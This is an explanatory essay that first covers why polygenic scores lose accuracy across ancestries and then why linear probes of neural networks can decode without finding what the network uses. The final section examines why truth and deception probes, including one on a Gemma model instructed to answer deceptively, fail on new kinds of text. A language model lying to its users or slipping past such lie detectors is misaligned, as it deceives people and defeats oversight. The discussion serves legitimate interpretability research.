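Both Alemu and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues used the 2020 formula to estimate how much of the loss comes from LD and allele frequency. They assumed equal causal effects and equal heritabilities, calculated the relative accuracy that the formula predicts, and compared it with the observed figure:

share of the loss explained = (1 − predicted relative accuracy) / (1 − observed relative accuracy)

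Saunders and colleagues studied smoking and drinking in 217,812 Americans. Their "American" ancestry group consists mainly of people with Latin American ancestry. The shares in the table are averages over traits, so they can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

| Study | Ancestry | Observed relative accuracy | Predicted from LD and frequency | Share of loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
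| Alemu and colleagues | African | 28% | 36% | 82% |
| Alemu and colleagues | East Asian | 31% | 79% | 34% |
| Alemu and colleagues | South Asian | 54% | 87% | 25% |
| Saunders and colleagues | African | 4% | 19% | 84% |
| Saunders and colleagues | East Asian | 23% | 49% | 67% |
| Saunders and colleagues | American | 36% | 65% | 56% |

For African ancestry, the two studies agree closely with each other and with the 86% the 2020 study found. But when a score has lost nearly all its accuracy, LD and frequency can explain most of the loss even if the score is much less accurate than the formula predicts. For smoking and drinking in African ancestry, LD and frequency explain 84% of the loss, yet the scores were only a fifth as accurate as predicted, so something else must also have reduced their accuracy.

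The estimates for East Asian ancestry vary much more. The 2020 study found 57%, which falls between the 34% and 67% in the table. These studies examined different traits and used different kinds of scores, so it is unclear whether LD and frequency cause most of the loss in this group.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the role of LD without the formula. LD patterns are more similar across populations in stretches of DNA that are rarely shuffled between generations, so markers there should transfer better, and they did. But even among the quarter of markers in the least-shuffled DNA, relative accuracy was 26% in East Asian ancestry and under 3% in African ancestry. Differences in LD therefore cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy.

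### From groups to individuals

Ancestry varies continuously, and a polygenic score's accuracy changes gradually with it. Even among people of European ancestry, Saunders and colleagues' score for taking up smoking explained 12.7% of the variance in the tenth genetically closest to the GWAS sample and 8.7% in the tenth furthest from it.

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how well genetic distance predicts the accuracy of polygenic scores for individuals. They ran GWAS of 15 physical traits in 336,923 UK Biobank participants whom they classed as white British, then tested the scores on 69,500 other participants. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the GWAS sample, scaled so that the average distance within that sample is 1. On this scale, Han Chinese people from Beijing are at about 102 and Yoruba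 people from Ibadan in Nigeria are at about 193.

Across groups of 278 people at similar genetic distances, the accuracy of the height score fell steadily as distance increased. But genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individuals' squared prediction errors for height. Across the 15 traits, an index of neighbourhood deprivation explained about as much of the variation as genetic distance did (between 0.02% and 0.53%), and for most traits it explained more. For 11 traits, errors were larger on average for people in more deprived areas.

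Even a severe loss of accuracy with genetic distance could produce a figure as small as 0.51%. Suppose a score explains 20% of the variance in half the population and 5% in the other half. The average squared error is then 0.80 of the trait's variance in the first half and 0.95 in the second. Individual squared errors vary far more than these averages do, because a poor score's predictions are sometimes right by luck and a good score's are often wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, knowing which half a person belongs to explains only about 0.4% of the variation in squared errors, even though the score is three quarters less accurate in the second half.

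The comparison with deprivation is more informative, because chance affects both measures. It suggests that circumstances, as well as ancestry, can make a score less reliable for some people. This may be because living conditions, and therefore people's traits, vary more in deprived areas.

The accuracy of the score for lymphocyte count, the number of one type of white blood cell, fell almost to zero even at short genetic distances, instead of declining gradually as expected. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the effects of the score's markers in the 38,992 test participants closest to the GWAS sample, and 31.7% of the effects had the opposite sign from the original estimate. For triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability, 9.6% did. Estimates from a smaller sample are noisier and will sometimes change sign by chance, but that should affect both traits. Wang and colleagues suggest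 that natural selection on the immune system has varied across time and place, causing unusually fast changes in which variants affect lymphocyte count.

For type 2 diabetes, the researchers flagged everyone whose score was above that of 75% of the GWAS sample. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the disease, stayed roughly constant at medium and long distances. Recall, the share of people with the disease who were flagged, rose at long distances.

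A score's recall and precision can both rise in a new population even if it no longer predicts the disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in the source population have diabetes, and the score flags 250 people, including 20 of those 50. Recall is 40% and precision is 8%. In another population, 100 of 1,000 people have diabetes, and differences in allele frequency push half of the population over the same threshold. If the score is unrelated to diabetes there, it will still flag about 50 of the 100 cases by chance, so recall will be about 50% and precision about 10%.

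### Do the causal effects differ?

To find out whether causal effects differ between populations, researchers need a comparison that holds LD fixed. Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, found one in people of mixed ancestry. Their method works as follows:

1. Build scores for 53 traits from 343,047 white British participants in UK Biobank.
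2. Take 8,003 participants with mostly African but some European ancestry, and work out which stretches of their chromosomes come from European ancestors.
3. Calculate one score from each person's European stretches and another from their African stretches.
4. Measure how much the trait rises for each extra unit of each score, and compare this with the rise in British participants.

Within a European stretch, markers and causal variants have the European pattern of LD, even if the rest of the person's DNA is African. The European stretches had almost the same effect in people of mostly African ancestry as in people of European ancestry, with an average ratio of 0.98 ± 0.07. The effect would be expected to differ if causal effects depended on other genes or circumstances that differ between the two groups. The African stretches had only about a third as much predictive power as the European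 ones.

This is strong evidence that causal effects are similar on average for most of these traits, at least within Britain. All the participants lived there, so the study provides little evidence about whether effects differ between countries such as Britain and Nigeria. The traits were mostly body measurements and levels of substances in blood. The average could also hide differences for individual traits, and there was weak evidence of one for lung function.

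Other estimates suggest that causal effects differ between ancestries. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier study of 26 traits in UK Biobank estimated an average correlation of only about 0.5 between causal effects in European and African ancestry. They suspect, but have not established, that the statistical treatment of the DNA data produced the difference. Between British and Japanese people, Martin and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 for height and 0.75 for body mass index. A correlation of 0.69 would by itself cut a score's relative accuracy to 48%, since the formula squares the correlation. For schizophrenia, however, Martin and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between East Asians and Europeans.

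Aw and colleagues argue that similar average effects do not rule out interactions between a variant and a person's ancestry. They simulated a model in which a variant's effect depends on the proportion of a person's genome that is African. The true effects in people of fully African and fully European ancestry had a correlation of 0.2, but the average effects on African and European stretches of the genome within a mixed population had a correlation of 0.989. This is because the ancestry of one stretch is only weakly related to the ancestry of the rest of a person's genome, so both kinds of stretch occur in people with similar overall ancestry.

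This is a serious problem for studies that only compare stretches of DNA within a mixed population. For example, *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* uses such a comparison in 97 people of mixed ancestry to argue that variants affect gene activity similarly on European and Latin American stretches. The problem is less serious for Hu and colleagues, who also compared European stretches across people with very different overall ancestry. That comparison should have shown a difference if effects depended strongly on the whole genome. But individuals could still respond differently to the same variant, as long as the differences average out within each group.

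Differences in causal effects are probably a minor reason why scores for physical traits lose accuracy in people of African ancestry in Britain. They may matter more between countries and for behaviour, where LD and allele frequency explain less of the loss. In Woodward and Kendler's terms, scores transfer poorly to people of African ancestry mostly because of non-causal associations rather than unstable causes, since the markers are unreliable proxies for causes that have similar effects in both populations.

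### What more diverse training data recover

In the one-marker example, a GWAS in the target population might find a better marker for the same causal variant. If the new marker's correlation with the variant were 0.9, it would explain 0.81 × 0.18b² = 0.146b², raising relative accuracy from 12% to 38%. The remaining loss would be permanent for this variant, because the causal allele is rarer in the target population and accounts for less of the variation between people there. The new study could make up for this loss only by finding other variants that are more common in the target population.

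Studying several populations together also makes it easier to identify the causal variants. Two variants that always occur together in Europeans may sometimes occur apart in another population, where researchers can then test which one affects the trait. A score made entirely of causal variants would not lose accuracy because of differences in LD. If Hu and colleagues are right about the effects, researchers could also use the same weights in every population.

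The main obstacle is the size of the available studies. For taking up smoking, Saunders and colleagues had GWAS results from 2,669,029 people of European ancestry but only 119,589 of African ancestry. Weights from a small study fit the target population's LD but contain more random error, whereas weights from a large European study are precise but fit the wrong population. A common compromise is to calculate both scores and combine them:

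combined score = c₁ × (European score) + c₂ × (target-population score)

Researchers choose c₁ and c₂ to give the best predictions in a separate sample from the target population.

Data from underrepresented groups can be valuable even in fairly small amounts. The East Asian GWAS of weekly drinking covered 160,775 people, compared with 2.4 million in the European one. Among people of East Asian ancestry, the East Asian score was still far more accurate than any other drinking score, mainly because of the ALDH2 variant. Few traits have a variant like that, so this is close to a best case. Wang, Namba and colleagues (2023) found in *Global Biobank analyses provide lessons for developing polygenic risk scores* that larger and more diverse GWAS improved accuracy, but that accuracy still varied between diseases, ancestries and biobanks. More diverse genetic data also cannot remove errors that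 come from people's circumstances, such as the larger errors for people in deprived parts of Britain.

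## Why an accurate probe need not find what the network uses

Like a polygenic score, a linear probe can predict well without finding a cause. The later layers of the network, which turn the activations into an answer, play no part in fitting the probe. If two networks had the same early layers but different later ones, fitting a probe to the last shared layer would give the same weights in both, even if only one network used the property the probe predicts.

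Some properties are easy to decode from a network before any training. So if a property is easy to decode from a trained network, it doesn't follow that training made it so because the later layers needed it.

### Untrained networks can be decodable

Alain and Bengio found that the early layers of an untrained network make handwritten digits easier to classify. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that we should expect this of any network with enough units. Each unit in an untrained network computes a different random function of the input. Given enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any property that varies smoothly with the input. For example, if one unit computes z + z² and another computes z², subtracting the second from the first gives z, which neither unit computes alone. Random functions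 don't cancel this neatly, but a probe that combines hundreds of them can leave very little error.

In a simulation to test this, each input was a point in a square, and the properties to recover were its two coordinates. Fixed random functions turned each point into 256 numbers, and a small network turned those numbers into activations. Once the network was about 100 units wide, probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network, as well as they did from one trained for the purpose.

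To tell the two networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues used a reverse test, which predicts the activations from the properties:

reverse R² = variance in the activations that the properties explain / total variance in the activations

Suppose an activation consists of ten uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the first is a copy of the property. A probe can put all its weight on the first number and reach an R² of 1, but the reverse R², for predicting the whole activation from the property, is only 0.1.

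In the simulation, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for wide untrained networks. For trained networks with 1,024 units, it was 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not, although probes decoded both perfectly.

In the simulation, 100 numbers were enough for random functions to match training, but 768 were not enough in a test on images. The researchers generated 20,000 cartoon scenes and probed DINOv3, a vision network from Meta whose activations have 768 numbers, for 12 coordinates of the people and animals in each scene. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. Choosing the probe's ridge penalty more carefully raised the untrained figure to 0.66, still well below the trained network's.

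The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained one. The 0.18 is low partly because 12 coordinates cannot account for everything in a picture. For one of the two drawing styles, Kutluozen and colleagues calculated that no 12 properties could explain more than 61% of the variance in the activations, and the coordinates explained 21%.

Training therefore adds something that random functions lack, but most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to what the probe predicts, at least linearly. The reverse test does not show what the network uses either, because a network could depend heavily on a property that it stores in a direction with little variance, and the reverse R² would be low. On two standard collections of simple images, the untrained DINOv3 even had a higher reverse R² than the trained one, although the trained one was easier to decode.

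### Probes that memorise

An older worry was that the probe itself might learn the task, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

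A linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2% accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. Hewitt and Liang used the gap between the two tasks, 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, to measure how much a probe's accuracy reflects the network. The linear probe's larger gap supports using linear probes, though even this probe memorised many of the random tags.

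Ranking ELMo's first and second layers by this gap instead of by accuracy also reversed their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second, at 31.4 points. Probes may have done better on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are a poor imitation of language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This criticism is fair if control tasks are meant to model grammar, but they still show how much a probe could achieve by memorising words.

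A property can become easier to decode during training while the directions that encode it account for less of what affects the model's predictions. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two small language models, using control tasks to correct for memorisation. At each stage, they also measured how much of the sensitivity of the model's prediction error lay in the directions that the probe used. Decodability usually rose throughout training. For part of speech and several other properties, however, the share of sensitivity in the probe's directions peaked early and then fell, although it stayed above the level for random tags.

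### Weight on a channel without a signal

A probe can also mislead us about where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with an imaginary brain recording. One channel picks up a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

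channel 1 = s + d

channel 2 = d

If the signal is 1 and the interference is 5, the channels read 6 and 5. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1. This subtraction recovers the signal exactly at every moment, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, but channel 2 does not contain it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example and calls a variable like the heartbeat a suppressor.

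The channel without the signal can even receive the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the average of channel 1 is 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while the average of channel 2 is zero in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, and the covariance between them is −0.30, so when the noise pushes channel 1 up it tends to push channel 2 down. The best decoder adds twice channel 2 to channel 1, which reduces the variance of the noise to

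1.02 + (4 × 0.15) − (4 × 0.30) = 0.42

The correlation with the condition rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Two thirds of the total weight is on a channel that by itself carries no information about the condition.

Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. They recommend calculating the covariance between each channel and the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, if the signal and the heartbeat are independent, this covariance is positive for channel 1 and zero for channel 2, as it should be.

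The remedy examines one channel at a time, like a GWAS, and has a similar limitation. The covariance shows which channels carry the signal, but not whether the rest of the brain responds to it.

The same applies to activations. If one activation number is s + d and another is d, later layers might subtract d, as the probe does, or they might use the first number alone despite the interference. The probe has weights of 1 and −1 in both cases. A well-designed probing task does not solve the problem either. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up designed to be as favourable as possible, in which the probe still put some weight on features other than the target concept.

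### How least squares inflates quiet directions

In a real network, a probe can have large weights on directions that carry only chance correlations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the reason from the ridge regression formula.

For any set of activations, we can find perpendicular directions, known as principal components, along which the activations are uncorrelated. This lets us work out the probe's weight on each direction separately. Take one direction, and let z be an activation's position along it and f the quantity that the probe predicts, both measured from their averages. The best weight w minimises the squared errors plus the ridge penalty, summed over n examples:

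Σ(w × z − f)² + λ × w²

At the minimum, the slope of this expression with respect to w is zero. Dividing the slope by 2 gives

Σ z × (w × z − f) + λ × w = 0

so w = Σzf / (Σz² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the position and the target, and the variance is that of the position. Ordinary least squares is the case in which λ is zero.

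Now take a direction that has no real relationship with the target. In a finite sample, the covariance will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is

(standard deviation of the direction × standard deviation of the target) / √n

Without a penalty, we divide this by the direction's variance, which is its standard deviation squared. The typical weight is therefore

standard deviation of the target / (standard deviation of the direction × √n)

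This weight grows as the activations vary less along the direction. The table assumes 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. It compares a low-variance direction, whose correlation with the target is due to chance, with a direction that carries information about the target.

| | Quiet noise direction | Real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.00011 (typical) | 0.3 |
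| Weight without a penalty | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.13 |

Without a penalty, the noise direction has almost four times the weight of the real one. The noise barely affects any single prediction, because its weight of 1.1 multiplied by a typical position of 0.01 is only about 0.01. But the probe still points mostly along the noise direction in activation space. The penalty cuts the noise direction's weight by a factor of more than 12,000, and the real direction's weight by only a little over half.

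Statisticians have known for decades that least squares is unstable in this way, and they recommended ridge regression because it predicts better on new data. Emneby and colleagues were interested instead in how the instability affects a researcher's attempt to intervene on the network using the probe's direction.

### Erasing a direction and swapping its value

Two kinds of intervention are common. Let v be the direction, as a unit vector, and h the activation. Erasing the direction removes the activation's position along it:

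new h = h − (v · h) × v

For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation h is (1, 2), the position of h along v is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v from h gives a new activation, (−0.32, 0.24), whose position along v is zero. The researcher then checks whether the network's answer changes.

Swapping replaces the position with the one from another input. If "base" is the input under study and "source" is the other one,

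new h = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) × v

If the source activation is (4, 3), its position along v is 4.8, so the swap moves the base activation from (1, 2) to (2.56, 4.08). If the network uses this direction to represent, say, a person's year of birth, its answer should now be closer to the source's. Swapping therefore tests whether the answer changes in the predicted way, while erasing tests only whether it changes.

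In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT, an early language model from Google, needs properties such as part of speech to predict missing words. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

The inflated weights in the last example would make a swap nearly useless. Suppose a probe has weights of 1.1 on the noise direction and 0.3 on the real one, and two inputs differ by 1 along the real direction and hardly at all along the noise direction. The probe's direction has a component of only 0.26 along the real direction, so the inputs differ by about 0.26 along the probe's direction. A swap therefore moves the activation by 0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07 along the real direction, or 7% of the difference between the inputs. With a thousand similar noise directions, it would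 move the activation by less than 0.01% of that difference.

### Probes that decode well and steer badly

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. The first was a small network trained to predict the next symbol produced by a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the probes predicted those three probabilities. The second was the smallest Llama-2 language model, given 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century. The probes predicted each person's year of birth from the activation at the last part of the name.

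In the small network, the researchers shifted activations so the probe would give new probabilities, then compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for those probabilities. In Llama-2, they swapped two people's positions along the probe's direction, then compared the decade the model predicted with the birth decade of the person whose position was used. In both cases, the intervention loss is the average squared difference.

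They compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, choosing the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss. They also used Distributed Alignment Search, which ignores decoding accuracy and learns a direction by repeatedly swapping values and adjusting the direction until the answers change as intended. The angles below are measured from this last direction, and 90° means that two directions have nothing in common. (For the small network, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, and the table gives the larger of the two angles between planes.)

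| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small network | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small network | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2 | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2 | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2 | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

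In both networks, the least-squares probe decoded most accurately but was the least effective for intervention. In Llama-2, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The probe explained 93% of the variance in years of birth in the data used to fit it, while the direction that gave the most control over the answer explained only 31%.

Even that control was limited. Taking square roots puts the model's answer typically 3.7 decades from the source person's before the swap and 2.5 decades after it. The ridge direction reduced the gap to 2.7 decades.

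Testing the probes on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama-2. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the names, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But in the small network, the least-squares probe was about eleven times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences and still had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Held-out accuracy can therefore reveal that a probe has memorised noise, but not that it relies on a real pattern that the network doesn't use.

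This also limits how much the noise argument explains. For the main results on the small network, the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. Yet over 90% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The formula explains why a tiny covariance there led to a huge weight, but not where the covariance came from. Emneby and colleagues leave that question open.

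In Llama-2, the ridge probe largely ignored the direction with the most variance, along which the activations varied about 6,700 times as much as along the probe's own direction. So the probe apparently did not work simply by favouring directions in which the activations vary a lot. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights approach the plain covariances between activations and target, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for interpretation. But the intervention loss rose again when the penalty became too large, so the covariances alone did not give the best direction for intervening.

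Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Researchers usually choose it by accuracy on held-out data, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for places and dates. Emneby and colleagues' results do not show that choosing it by accuracy would find an equally good direction. Their study covered only one large language model and only probes for quantities. Most probes predict categories with logistic regression, for which the formula does not hold.

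### Decodable but unused, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts up to ten black shapes in an image, and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. The network divides the image into patches and computes an activation for each, plus one for a summary token that collects information from the whole image. The network's answer comes from this token.

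They probed each kind of activation for the total count, then swapped whole activations between two images. One image showed a square and a rectangle, and the other showed only the same square in the same place. Swapping the square's activation should make no difference if that activation describes only the square.

In the middle layers, moving the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe could not decode the count accurately from such activations. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the objects' activations with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer.

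Probes could decode the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token affected the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the token is still receiving information from the objects in the middle layers, which can override a swapped value. By the final layers, they suggest, this transfer is complete, so the objects' activations no longer matter.

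The results were similar across 20 pairs of images, although swaps did not always produce the full count. Moving the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The activation seems to carry only rough information about the total, which fits the weak probe results. But weak probe accuracy does not prove that precise information is missing, because the network could store it in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

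*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* describes a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The 2026 study tried to decode from the model's activations whether it was working on a navigation problem or a true-or-false logic problem. The direction with a very strong effect on the model's output was only 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe that used the whole activation was always right. The two kinds of problem use such different words that almost any other direction separates them.

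A probe may also combine information the network uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.

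Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Erasing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's true-or-false answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number erased. Erasing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and erasing random features reversed about 1%.

Some of the gap between the first two groups is to be expected, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's direction alone was a poor guide to which of its features mattered, but when the researchers also took into account how active each feature was, the features they selected from the probe reversed 17.6% of answers.

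### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may change nothing because the method does not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to test whether a language model uses an early signal of its final answer while it writes out its reasoning. To check their method, the researchers first shifted the activation at the point where the model gives its answer, where a working method should have an effect. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Without this check, they might have reported that the model does not use the signal.

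A network may also store the same information in several places, or have backup components that take over when one direction changes. Erasure can remove too little or too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading methods and finds that all of them face a tradeoff between fully changing the intended property and leaving other properties alone. Methods that replace a property's value were generally more complete and more reliable than methods that remove the property.

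A successful swap can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output:

unit 1 = x, unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = x

output = (0 × unit 1) + (2 × unit 2) + (1 × unit 3) = x

Unit 3 carries the information. Unit 1 also contains x but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Now consider the direction that points equally along units 1 and 2, and swap its value from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

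1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) for the source and (1, 0, 1) for the base.
2. Along the chosen direction, their positions differ by 4/√2.
3. Moving the base activation by that amount adds 2 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is (2 × 2) + 1 = 5.

The output is what it would be if the direction carried the input's value to the output, but the network normally carries that value through unit 3, which the swap did not change. The difference between the two inputs came from unit 1, and the effect on the output came from unit 2, which is never active in normal use.

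Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to", where the right name is Anna. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a direction within one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping in another sentence's value along that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%. But when they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the effect fell to 13.5%, and swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference.

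The same method also found a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output) that passed these checks. Swapping along this direction reduced the preference by 141%, which made the wrong name the favourite on average. Removing the disconnected part lowered the reduction only to 128%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion" and show that unit 3 in the three-unit network would also fail the check, even though it really carries the information. The direction along unit 3 has a component that does not affect the output, because raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 changes nothing. If we remove that component, the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of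 only 1.8.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the reduction in preference is a better measure, since several components share the task and the combined effect of three components, each with an effect this size, would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right about the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different axes for its hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. If swapping one direction has a large effect and swapping the whole layer has none, the rest of the layer must normally cancel that direction's effect. Whether this is called an illusion or a discovery about the network, the direction does not explain how the model normally picks the right name.

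This matters for the results on years of birth because Emneby and colleagues used the same search method to set their standard of comparison. They argue that they limited the risk by copying only values that occur for real inputs. Copying real values is not a complete safeguard, because the misleading swap in the three-unit network also copies one and still produces a combination, (3, 2, 1), that no input would. It is more reassuring that their directions are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely, and that the ridge probes, whose weights were fitted without any interventions, came within 30° of the same directions.

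## Why probes for truth and deception fail on new kinds of text

Probes for truth and deception would be most useful on statements nobody has checked and lies nobody has noticed. But researchers have to fit them to examples whose labels they already know, usually simple facts or lies they instructed a model to tell. Poor transfer is therefore a more serious problem for these probes than for one that predicts parts of speech. Some researchers think language models represent truth along one general direction, and others think each kind of text has its own direction.

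### From comparing numbers to translating Spanish

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported some of the most encouraging early results. They wrote several sets of simple statements, each with its own template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and fitted probes to Llama-2 activations on one or two sets at a time. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

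They also tested whether the probes only detect text to which the model assigns a high probability. For the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the statement. For negated versions of the same statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe fitted to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the negated statements, so probability alone does not reliably indicate whether a statement is true.

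Marks and Tegmark's results already suggested that truth probes might fail on new kinds of text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in one direction, and "smaller than" statements in the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly. They used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not tell whether the probes responded to truth or to something like "commonly believed".

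### Negated statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

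Guessing would have given 0.5, so these probes must have picked up something that reliably goes against truth in negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a candidate, which is whether the two names in a statement are closely associated:

| Statement | True? | Are the names associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
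| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the names are associated and −1 if they are not. Suppose the network represents both, and the probe gives them weights w₁ and w₂:

output = (w₁ × t) + (w₂ × a)

In affirmative statements a equals t, so the output is (w₁ + w₂) × t. In negated statements a equals −t, so the output is (w₁ − w₂) × t. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the output is t for affirmative statements and −0.2t for negated ones, so false negated statements score higher than true ones. Affirmative statements determine only the sum of the weights, so any two weights with the same sum fit them equally well. The same thing happens in genetics when a marker's correlation with a causal variant changes sign between populations.

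Fitting the probe to both kinds of statement solves this problem, because association no longer predicts truth. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements improved transfer to other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones improved transfer even to sets with quite different wording.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7 the shares were about 38% and 10%. At layer 12, which an earlier study had examined, both were about 33%, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse accounted for the larger share. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, when the model computes one in later layers.

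A change of format can have a similar effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a probe to statements in plain text and tested it on the same kind of statements in a chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

### Seven tasks, seven directions

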